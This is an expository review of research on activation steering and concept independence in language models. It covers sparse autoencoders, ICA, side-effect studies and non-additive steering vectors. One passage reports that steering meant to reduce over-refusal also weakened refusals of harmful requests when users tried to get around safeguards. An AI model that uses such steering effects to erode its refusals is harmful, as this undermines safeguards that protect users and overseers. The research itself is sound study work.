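Entropy measures how spread out the data are. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the data as a whole, and shorter distances between neighbours within a block roughly mean lower entropy in that block. Rotating the data to bring neighbours closer within each block therefore reduces the dependence between blocks. The method starts with small blocks and merges any two whose mutual information, relative to their size, stays above a threshold.

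Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that a nonlinear map can make the coordinates of any data independent, so independent coordinates from such a map are no evidence about the model. Rotations are much more constrained, so low dependence between coordinates after a rotation is better evidence of structure in the activations.

In GPT-2 Small, the estimated mutual information between blocks fell substantially during training. Different blocks in one layer encoded the current token, the token before it, the position in the text and the topic. To check whether the model uses these blocks, Huang and Hahn swapped one block at a time between inputs that differ in one known piece of information, such as the previous token. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 if a single block has nearly all the effect.

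| Way of choosing the blocks | Average score |
|---|---|
| Minimizing neighbour distance | 0.71 |
| Clustering sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Main directions of variance (better of two versions) | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

The 0.71 comes from the settings that scored best on these tests, so it is somewhat optimistic. The new method also didn't always score higher. For the name of a sentence's subject, clustering scored 0.74 before any adjustment for block size or variance, while the new method scored 0.50.

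Further tests of the method on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B used prompts that contradict facts the model learned in training. For example, a prompt might contain the claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about the prize's field. The model can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". In Qwen, a block of 256 dimensions mainly affected recall, and a separate block of 64 mainly affected copying.

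These findings concern statistical independence. The blocks are orthogonal only because the method requires it. Each block has at least 32 dimensions and probably holds many concepts. So there is reasonable evidence that broad kinds of information occupy fairly independent parts of an activation, but we can't infer from this whether sentiment is independent of formality.

### What independent component analysis leaves behind

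Independent component analysis looks for single coordinates instead of blocks. It whitens the data and then finds the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. It always returns a rotation, even if none makes the coordinates fully independent, so the remaining dependence has to be measured separately.

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, did this for word embeddings with 300 dimensions. These come from an older type of model that gives each word one vector regardless of context. For two components Sᵢ and Sⱼ, each with mean 0 and variance 1, they calculated

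E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²),

the average over all words of the product of the squares. Independence would make it 1. Suppose instead that two components are both zero for half the words and both ±√2 for the rest, with random signs. Their correlation is zero because the signs are unrelated, but the measure is 2 because they are always large together.

Some pairs of components in the word embeddings were dependent to about this degree. A component for cooked dishes scored 1.93 with one for beer, and a component for DNA and proteins scored 2.32 with one for acids and hydrogen. The dishes component scored 0.99 with a component for statesmen and philosophers. Words related to both components in a pair account for much of the excess. For "ribose", a sugar found in RNA, the product was 3,756.

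A language model also judged whether a component was closer in meaning to the one it depended on most or to a random one with low dependence. It chose the strongly dependent component 69% of the time and the weakly dependent one 27%. So even the most independent coordinates that a rotation can find remain dependent when their meanings are related. The components are orthogonal by construction after whitening, so this result concerns statistical independence.

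Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to activations from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They first scaled every activation to the same length, because a few very large ones would otherwise make the fitting less stable. Many components had readable meanings, such as a grammatical pattern or a type of context, and their distributions were further from a bell curve than those of random directions or sparse autoencoder directions. But a component can be far from a bell curve and still depend on others, as the dishes and beer components do.

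### Sparse autoencoder features depend on one another

Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep few latents active, which doesn't make those latents independent. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *The Geometry of Concepts* that groups of features that tend to be active together also lie close together in activation space, far more than chance would predict. This links statistical dependence to a lack of orthogonality. Toy models by Prieto and colleagues suggest this happens because overlapping directions help a network reconstruct features that occur together. The pattern holds for large groups, though, so we can't use it to determine how much two particular features overlap.

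Features can also be dependent because they exclude each other. Huang and Hahn point out that if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token. The features for different previous tokens are therefore strongly dependent, although they never occur together.

The training objective can create further dependence through absorption, which Shi and colleagues list among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Suppose the activation for "dog" is p + q, where p is the direction for animals, q is the direction that distinguishes dogs from other animals, and the two are perpendicular and have length 1. An "animal" latent with direction p and a "dog" latent with direction q would reconstruct the activation with a total strength of 2. A single latent with direction (p + q)/√2 needs a strength of only about 1.41. Because training favours a lower total strength, it favours a "dog" latent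 that absorbs the animal part, and the "animal" latent stays off for dogs.

When a "dog" latent absorbs the "animal" latent's role on text about dogs, the two are never active together, even though every dog is an animal. Switching off the "animal" latent to stop a model from discussing animals would then miss dogs. Absorption is a fault of the dictionary, so dependence between latents isn't always evidence of dependence in the model. Park and colleagues suggest describing hierarchies by animal, mammal − animal and so on. If their theory is right, this would separate the levels cleanly.

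Dependence across time, which is statistical rather than geometric, is another problem. A text about baseball is usually still about baseball ten tokens later, so a topic latent's value at one token helps predict its later values. The standard training objective misses this dependence because it scores each token's activation separately and ignores their order. Counting which latents are active on the same token misses it too.

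### Concepts that need more than one direction

Engels and colleagues (2024) found the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, as well as one for the months of the year. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites their work as showing that some concepts inherently need several dimensions.

In an idealized version, the model places day k at

(x, y) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

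The two axes are at right angles, and x and y are uncorrelated if all days are equally common. But x and y are far from independent, because x² + y² = 1, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values for y. If we scale both coordinates to variance 1, the measure that Oyama and colleagues used is 0.5 however we rotate the axes, whereas independence would give 1. Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible because it doesn't split into separate lower-dimensional features.

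This dependence is harmless if we treat the day as one factor with two coordinates. The plane that holds the circle could still be orthogonal to the directions for other concepts, and the day could be statistically independent of them. The dependence causes problems when someone edits x alone, because the edit moves the activation off the circle to a point that represents no day.

A dictionary with one direction per day has a similar problem. Directions for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and those for days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. Adding the Monday direction therefore also raises the dot-product reading for Tuesday and lowers the one for Thursday. Such a dictionary could describe every day accurately without giving independent control over any of them. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial share of papers invoking the linear representation hypothesis use it mainly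 as an assumption to justify tools such as probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors.

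## Does steering one concept leave the others unchanged?

The effect of steering one concept on another depends on how later layers process the edited activation, not only on the angle between the two concepts' directions. Researchers therefore have to steer one concept and measure the others, as Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences whose concepts they controlled.

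### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates random English sentences, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." It labels each sentence with its voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. The four concepts normally vary independently, but the researchers could also correlate positive sentiment with science by including more sentences that have both.

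The researchers trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. The standard kind uses a ReLU. The Top-K autoencoder keeps the 128 largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. SpADE bases each latent on the activation's distance from a learned point, so it can represent concepts that a flat boundary can't separate. They also trained sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of texts.

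Before steering anything, they checked how well the latents matched the labels, using four scores that are best at 1:

- Disentanglement is high if each latent helps to predict only one concept. For a single latent it is 1 − H, where H is 0 if all the latent's predictive importance goes to one concept and 1 if the importance is spread evenly.
- Completeness is high if each concept depends on only one latent.
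- Informativeness is high if a classifier can recover the concepts from all the latents together.
- Explicitness is high if a simple classifier is enough to do so.

All the autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but relatively low on completeness. So most latents concerned one concept, but each concept was spread over several latents. Probes generally gained little from using more than about ten latents.

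The match between latents and concepts was also fairly robust to correlations in the training data. Mueller and colleagues scored each concept by how strongly its best single latent correlated with its label. This score held steady for SpADE until the correlation between science and positive sentiment exceeded 0.5, and for sparse shift autoencoders even when the two were perfectly correlated. Publicly available autoencoders trained on ordinary text did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences.

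Given these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. Since each concept was spread over several latents, they thought changing one latent might affect its target concept too little, but they didn't expect it to affect other concepts much.

### What the edits changed

For each concept value, such as "past tense", the researchers chose the latent most correlated with it. They set this latent to five times its highest activation in the training data, decoded the result, and added back the reconstruction error. They then used linear probes in the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value had changed.

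Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in value j when the experimenter steers the latent for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of latent i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|,
independence of concept i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|.

Selectivity compares a latent's effect on its target with its effects on everything else. Independence compares how much a concept is affected by its own latent with how much it is affected by all the others. In both measures, the sum over the others leaves out every value of the target's own concept, since making a sentence more scientific should make it less like news.

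Selectivity has no upper limit. A score of 1 means the off-target effects add up to the same size as the effect on the target. A score of 0.25 means they add up to four times the effect on the target. For example, the target's log-odds might rise by 2 while the changes in the other values add up to 8.

These totals can make individual side effects seem larger than they are, because the four concepts have 11 values in total and each sum covers seven to nine off-target values. At a selectivity of 0.25, the average off-target change is about half the size of the target change. A latent that moved every value equally would score only 0.11 to 0.14.

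The table gives the average score for each kind of autoencoder, with the best score for any single latent or concept in brackets. "Correlation" is the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the autoencoder's training data.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
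| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Every average is below 1, so the off-target effects typically outweighed the intended one. Even steering the most selective latent, which scored 1.29, changed the other concepts in total about three-quarters as much as it changed the target. Steering a latent raised the log-odds of its own concept but also changed many others, so high disentanglement among the latents didn't lead to independent control.

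Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 had no consistent effect, and average selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons. This is only weak evidence that correlated training data does no harm, because the researchers correlated just one pair of values, which would have little influence on an average over all of them.

Choosing the wrong latents might explain the poor selectivity, since Arad and colleagues had found that the latents that detect a concept rarely control it. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with latents chosen for their influence on the final probes. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly.

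The probes may account for some of the measured side effects. Mueller and colleagues checked on ordinary activations that each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. But setting a latent to five times its maximum can produce activations unlike those the probes were trained on. Using a lower value, or counting changes in the generated text directly, might result in fewer measured side effects.

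They also acknowledge that their generated sentences vary much less than ordinary text and that they studied only four concepts, all of them categories rather than quantities.

### Edits that add up and still spill over

Mueller and colleagues then steered two latents at once, at five strengths. They predicted each result by adding the changes from steering each latent separately. The predictions had an R² of 0.98 to 1.00 for every autoencoder in both models, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation. Mueller and colleagues call such latents disjoint, meaning that their effects don't interact.

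Edits can be exactly additive without being selective. Suppose one edit, meant to change only sentiment, raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 0.5, while another, meant to change only tense, raises past tense by 2 and positive sentiment by 0.4. If applying both raises positive sentiment by 2.4 and past tense by 2.5, their effects add exactly, even though each edit also changes the concept targeted by the other.

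In vector terms, suppose that two edits shift the final activation by u₁ and u₂, and that a probe reads a concept with the weights r. The reading then changes by

r·(u₁ + u₂) = r·u₁ + r·u₂.

This is true for any values of the two terms, but independent control requires r·u to be zero for every edit aimed at a different concept.

The sparse shift autoencoders' R² of 1.00 is less informative than the others. Mueller and colleagues applied those edits in the last layer, where the probes also read, so there were no later layers in which the edits could interact. Additivity then follows from the arithmetic. They edited the ReLU and Top-K latents in the middle of the model, with several nonlinear layers still to come, so those results do tell us something about the model. (The next section covers cases in which additivity fails.)

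Mueller and colleagues' results show that two latents don't necessarily control separate concepts, even if they don't interact. Researchers testing for independence therefore have to measure the other concepts after each edit.

### Moving Paris to Japan

Facts are a stricter test than sentiment or tense, because steering should change one definite answer and leave others the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds such a test from five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each entity has several attributes, such as a city's country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

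As in distributed alignment search, the edit replaces part of the activations in one run with the same part from another. For example, it might copy the part that supposedly holds the continent from a run about Tokyo into a run about Paris. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes as intended. The Iso score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The overall score is their average:

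Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso).

Huang and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing what to swap in Llama 2 7B. The table shows their overall scores, as percentages, on entities and on prompt wordings not used in training.

| What the experimenter swaps | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
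| Directions from an adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, also trained to isolate | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Distributed alignment search, also trained to isolate | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would never change the target attribute and would always preserve the others. Sparse autoencoders therefore did slightly worse than no edit, and even the best method did only 10 to 16 points better. These were early autoencoders with 16,384 latents, trained on sentences that mentioned the entities, so newer ones might do better. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, now includes this test.

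A method can be trained to isolate one attribute by penalizing swaps that also change another. Without that penalty, swapping the continent found by distributed alignment search also changed the time zone 62% of the time. With it, most such side effects became small. Language could be separated from continent, but no method could separate language from country or latitude from longitude.

Isolation also improved with depth. When the edited attribute was a city's country, the best method's Iso score rose from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16. Edits in earlier layers can therefore have larger side effects even when they change the intended answer. Huang and colleagues edited only the last token of each entity's name, so they might have missed better places to separate the attributes.

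### Side effects across dozens of behaviours

Steering is more often used to change a model's behavior than its factual claims. In 2024, Anthropic showed that amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, published later that year, examined whether steering could also reduce social bias. According to *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a summary from DAIR.AI, the study covered 29 features related to bias and found that steering them sometimes had off-target effects. But the broad effect of steering a neutrality feature was useful, because it reduced nine kinds of social bias without making the text worse.

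Later studies measured side effects more systematically. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, defined 67 behaviours, from concision to giving emotional support, and made a steering vector for each by difference of means. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. The researchers steered with those vectors on 96 prompts, at five strengths that kept the text readable, and another model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

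Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 affected behaviours for each one steered. Most effects were modest, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of steering strengths, but the largest exceeded one point. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects were not just a general response to disturbing the activation.

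The effects also weren't symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of concepts where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict such cases. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

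A few patterns accounted for most of the changes. One, which runs from brief to elaborate answers, explained about 64% of the variance. For example, steering for initiative tends to make a model explain more and be less concise. But when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, about half the significant side effects remained largely unchanged.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) examined behaviours that matter for safety, using 18 datasets in nine groups. These cover social bias, hallucination, reasoning, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy. The study steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with five methods. Two remove or adjust a difference of means, one is contrastive activation addition, and two add the main direction in which contrasting activations vary, either in one layer or in many.

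Their score for side effects, which they call entanglement, is

√(average of (steered score − original score)²),

where the average covers every dataset outside the target group. Squaring means that improvements count as well as losses, so a high score isn't necessarily bad.

Social behaviours and moral or political judgement changed most, whichever target the researchers chose. The typical change was above 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other models. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Reasoning changed by less than 2%, so a researcher who checks only for lost reasoning ability would miss most of the side effects.

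Some side effects were hard to foresee. Steering Gemma and Llama to stop contradicting the text in their prompts also shifted the political opinions they agreed with, to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Across all attempts to reduce hallucination, the political shifts ranged from 25% rightward to 28% leftward. In Qwen, reducing one form of social bias could increase another.

Siu and colleagues reduced these side effects but did not eliminate them. Their standard setup rejected any vector that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Dropping that check often more than doubled entanglement. Applying the edit only to prompts that resembled the target cases brought entanglement down again, with similar or better results on the target. This worked poorly for bias because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary ones for the method to tell them apart.

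In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish side effects on general abilities, on behaviours close to the target, and on those same behaviours under unusual conditions. They found that steering meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests also weakened their refusals of harmful ones when users tried to get around the safeguards.

### What a model reports and what it does

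Steering one concept sometimes leaves another unchanged even when one would expect both to change. For example, a person who becomes more willing to take risks should both say so and take more risks. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether one direction changes both self-reports and behavior in language models.

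They tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3. They measured behaviour with two games, in which the model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. Going further earns more but risks a loss. They collected self-reports with two questionnaires, one about willingness to take risks and one about general personality.

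The researchers made steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. The table gives the median effect for each group, in multiples of the typical variation among random directions. The researchers counted an effect as real if it was above 3.5.

| Source of the steering vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 to 33.4, depending on the questionnaire |
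| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering vectors derived from descriptions and personality profiles changed what the models reported about themselves but had no real effect on behaviour in any of 40 tests. Vectors derived from the models' own choices strongly affected behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on self-report. Stronger steering didn't change this pattern.

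Only the vectors from instructions seemed to affect both, and simpler cues explained much of their effect on behaviour. For example, the instruction "Flip as many cards as possible" could produce a vector for large numbers rather than for risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues projected out twelve directions for such cues, the vectors from instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while those from the models' own choices kept 74%.

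The directions that changed behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-report. After the researchers projected one kind out of the other, the vectors kept 92% to 102% of their effect. Adding a behaviour vector and a self-report vector together moved behaviour and self-report in the same direction 91% of the time. When the researchers reversed the self-report vector, the models reported less risk while taking more, or reported more while taking less, in 69% to 89% of cases.

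This is good evidence of separate control over two outputs, but it is less clear that the behaviour vectors represent risk-taking. A vector made from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it may represent something closer to a tendency to turn over more cards. Kocielnik and colleagues also studied only one trait, in moderately sized models making single decisions rather than carrying out long tasks.

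The study also shows that a factor's label can mislead. Someone who steered "risk-taking" with a vector made from descriptions and checked the result with a questionnaire would conclude that the edit had worked, even though behavior in the games would hardly change.

### Where off-target effects come from

The evidence suggests that some off-target effects come from how researchers make the edit, some from how the model represents concepts, and some from real connections between the concepts.

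How steering one concept affects others depends partly on the method. The card instructions, for example, produced vectors that relied heavily on cues about quantity. Siu and colleagues tested two methods with the same target on Llama, and both made it less likely to state things without support. The method based on the main direction of variation also made Llama contradict its prompt less often, while contrastive activation addition made it do so more often.

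If a method causes side effects, a better one should reduce them. Training for isolation reduced them in Huang and colleagues' test. *STR* (2026) extends this idea to steering behaviour. It trains a replacement for part of the model on examples of behaviours that the edit should preserve. This kind of training requires someone to specify those behaviours in advance, which is difficult when the side effect is something like a change in political opinions.

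Steering too strongly can also damage a model's general abilities. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering one latent in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. Steering an unrelated latent lowered them by a similar amount, so the loss depended little on which concept was steered. But general damage can't explain Ong and colleagues' results, since random directions had almost no effect in their experiments. Yang and colleagues also found that some weak edits improved scores for things other than the target.

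Other side effects seem to come from the model. All five supervised methods in Huang and colleagues' test failed to separate latitude from longitude, although they used different training objectives. Llama 2 may use some of the same directions for both attributes because both are numbers of the same form. Their meaning doesn't explain the failure, because a city's latitude is little help in predicting its longitude.

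Further training can change the side effects too. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tests steering meant to reduce social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition contributes to differences between models, because features that share dimensions may overlap differently in each, but they didn't test this. Researchers also usually make a new vector for each model, so some of the differences may come from the vectors rather than the models.

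Some concepts depend on others. If Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia, so an edit that changes the country but not the continent produces an inconsistent answer. Huang and colleagues' score counts a change in the continent as a failure, even though it may be a correct inference from the new country. It is less clear whether the language should change too, since a French-speaking city could in principle be anywhere.

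Connections in meaning explain much less about the other results. Mueller and colleagues' grammar allows every combination of tense, voice, sentiment and domain, yet steering one still changed the others. Ong and colleagues tried to predict side effects from how similar their written definitions of the behaviours were, but the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.10. If thoroughness and openness about uncertainty went together, steering either one should raise the other.

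The cause of the pattern of brief and elaborate answers is less clear. The largest pattern explained about 64% of the variance under steering but only 9% to 10% without it, so the behaviours don't normally vary together this much. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects. Prompts asking for a behaviour may tend to ask for more elaborate answers than prompts suppressing it, which would give many of the vectors a shared component. Alternatively, the model's later layers may produce the same change of style in response to many different vectors. Removing the shared component from the vectors before steering would help distinguish these explanations.

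Ong and colleagues could partly predict side effects without steering the model at all. From ordinary text, they trained a linear map W from the layer where they add vectors to a later layer, and a probe with weights rⱼ for each behaviour in that later layer. Their prediction for the effect of steering vector vᵢ on behaviour j is

rⱼ·(Wvᵢ).

This approach treats the edit and the reading separately, so it can predict different effects in the two directions. For the strongest tenth of the predicted side effects, it was right 68% to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was much less accurate at ranking all the side effects by size and sign, with average correlations of 0.27 to 0.39. Two separate measurements of the same side effects correlated at about 0.8 to 0.9, so most of the structure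 remains unpredicted.

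## Do edits add up, and does a stronger push give more of the same?

Steering with directions depends on two working assumptions. Making a vector longer should give more of the same concept, and adding two vectors should produce both of their effects. The sparse autoencoder latents that Mueller and colleagues steered in pairs fit the second assumption almost perfectly (R² of 0.98 to 1.00), but an experiment from November 2026 contradicts both assumptions.

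### One vector that steers for four tasks

Hewitt used gradient descent to train steering vectors for common language models. Training favored vectors that made the desired responses more likely, and it included a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Such a penalty helps keep a vector from changing the model's predictions more than the task requires.

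One of the four tasks was to respond with negative sentiment to requests such as writing a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and another language model judged the sentiment. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work but switched because ordinary responses are already slightly positive.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model for the first task only, adding α₂v for the second only, and so on. Moving from a smaller of these strengths to a larger one therefore changes which task the model is steered for, rather than giving more of the same behaviour.

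In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task. Their sum steers for an unrelated third task rather than both of the original ones.

A few neurons with ReLU steps are enough to produce both effects. Let s be the strength along a single direction, and suppose that later layers trigger two behaviours by the amounts

T₁ = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2),
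T₂ = ReLU(s − 1) − 2·ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3).

Doubling the strength of the push from s = 1 to s = 2 replaces one behaviour with the other, as T₁ goes from 1 to 0 and T₂ goes from 0 to 1.

For the second experiment, let a and b be the strengths along two directions, and let the three behaviours be ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a + b − 1). Raising only a to 1 triggers the first behaviour, and raising only b to 1 triggers the second. Raising both to 1 triggers only the third. A language model has a great many neurons, and although nobody designed them to do this, gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for a vector that happens to activate the right combination.

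### Are these vectors unnatural?

One objection is that Hewitt used gradient descent to train these vectors to behave this way, so the directions a model uses for its own concepts might still scale and add as expected.

Hewitt sees no reason to call a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder direction more natural than a vector trained by gradient descent. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is itself an odd object, and trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt accepts that a formal definition of naturalness may exclude these counterexamples, but invites anyone who relies on the distinction to give one and show that it does.

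The point about averages has some support, since a difference of means can pick up other factors, as Bhattarai and Alhanai also note. The point about steering quality is weaker, because a vector that steers well may not be one the model normally uses. A definition could reasonably start with the earlier test of both adding and removing a direction.

Strongly nonlinear representations can also arise when researchers aren't looking for them. Hewitt cites Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained recurrent networks on a repetition task and found that the networks represented positions in a sequence in nested layers, like an onion. But those networks are not much like large language models, so Hewitt wanted a counterexample in an ordinary large language model.

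The result proves that a direction need not represent one concept at every strength. It doesn't establish how often vectors made by the usual methods behave this way, and Hewitt acknowledges that some directions may be truly linear. Hewitt concludes that linearity is an interesting approximation, but that researchers shouldn't rely on it, especially for safety, and should instead test each intervention thoroughly. The variation in steering results described earlier supports that advice even if these particular vectors seem artificial.

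### Why the autoencoder latents added up

The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments differ in several ways. The autoencoder latents came from patterns in ordinary activations and were not trained to interact. Gradient descent, however, could shape Hewitt's vectors to exploit any interactions the later layers allow, at the strengths where the vectors were useful.

Strength matters because any smooth network is nearly additive for small edits. If two edits push the activation by αu and βw, the change in a later reading is roughly

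α·(effect of u) + β·(effect of w) + αβ·(interaction),

leaving out each edit's own curvature and higher terms. Suppose each effect is 1 and the interaction is 0.05. At strength 1 the interaction is 0.05 against a combined effect of 2, which is easy to miss. At strength 10 it is 5 against 20.

The researchers also measured different things. Mueller and colleagues used linear probes to read log-odds, while Hewitt judged generated text. Suppose the log-odds of a behaviour start at −4 and each of two edits raises them by 3. One edit brings the log-odds to −1, and both bring them to 2. The probability of the behaviour rises from 2% to 27% with one edit and to 88% with both, which is more than the 52% expected from adding the two increases in probability. The effects of edits can therefore look non-additive in text even when they add exactly in log-odds.

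This can't explain how two behaviours turn into a third. However, the probes covered only 11 concept values, all from the grammar that generated the sentences. If a pair of latents had produced an unrelated behaviour, the probes would probably have missed it.

### Combining several traits

A more practical test is to add ordinary steering vectors for several traits and examine the text the model produces. Hewitt cites van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026) as evidence that steering several concepts at once robustly is hard. Both papers also propose techniques that improve such steering, so the difficulty comes at least partly from the method used.

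The vectors for 36 writing styles, described earlier, also combined poorly. The researchers compared common ways of combining them, and with every method the traits weakened significantly as they added more vectors. Settings that preserved the traits better tended to make the text less coherent, and they had to tune the balance separately for each case.

Geometry accounts for some of this even if the concepts don't interact. The sum of k perpendicular vectors of equal length is √k times as long as each one, so four vectors push the activation twice as far as one. If the model's text degrades when the activation moves any farther than one vector pushes it, each of the four has to shrink to half its strength. The sum grows faster when the vectors point partly in the same direction. With a cosine of 0.5 between every pair, four vectors push 3.2 times as far as one, and each has to shrink to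 about a third.

*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) proposes K-Steering, a nonlinear method that moves the activation by gradient steps, recalculating the direction along the way, instead of adding fixed vectors. On two new datasets, of conversational tones and debating styles, it combined attributes about as well as existing methods or better. Taking more steps improved the results smoothly when the steps were small, but several large steps could still degrade the output.

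Some of the difficulty in combining concepts may exist even without activation edits. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompts can control two concepts at once, and found that models have difficulty combining them even when the concepts seem independent. A fair test of combined steering vectors should therefore compare them with a prompt for the same combination, rather than with the exact sum of their separate effects.

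### A push both turns and stretches the activation

The strength α looks like a single dial, but adding a vector changes two things. It turns the activation towards the steering direction, and it usually makes the activation longer. Take an activation of length 10 at right angles to a steering direction of length 1:

| Strength α | New length | Angle turned | Cosine with the steering direction |
|---|---|---|---|
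| 5 | 11.2 | 27° | 0.45 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 20 | 22.4 | 63° | 0.89 |
| 40 | 41.2 | 76° | 0.97 |

Doubling α from 5 to 10 turns the activation by another 18 degrees, while doubling it from 20 to 40 adds only 13 degrees and mostly stretches the activation. An activation of length 20 would turn by only 27 degrees at α = 10, so the same vector steers some tokens much more than others.

Most models rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer, so later layers respond mainly to its angle. This helps explain Hewitt's first experiment, where four strengths of one vector produced four different angles and therefore gave the later layers four different inputs.

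In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the two effects in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each dataset, they computed a difference of means from 256 pairs of texts and scaled it to length 1.

Linear probes trained on activations scaled to the same length did about as well as probes trained on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. So for these concepts, almost all the information is in the activation's direction. That counts against a literal reading of "strength is length", although yes-or-no labels such as positive or negative sentiment don't directly test intensity.

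If only the angle mattered, the best edit would rotate the activation and keep its length. Let r be the activation's length, s the steering direction, and w the direction of the part of the activation at right angles to s. The edit

h′ = β·r·(γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·w)

gives every token the same cosine γ with the steering direction, and β sets the new length as a multiple of the old one. With β = 1 this is called spherical steering. The researchers compared six methods, which differed in whether they kept the length and whether they gave every token the same angle. They applied each edit three-quarters of the way through the model, at every token.

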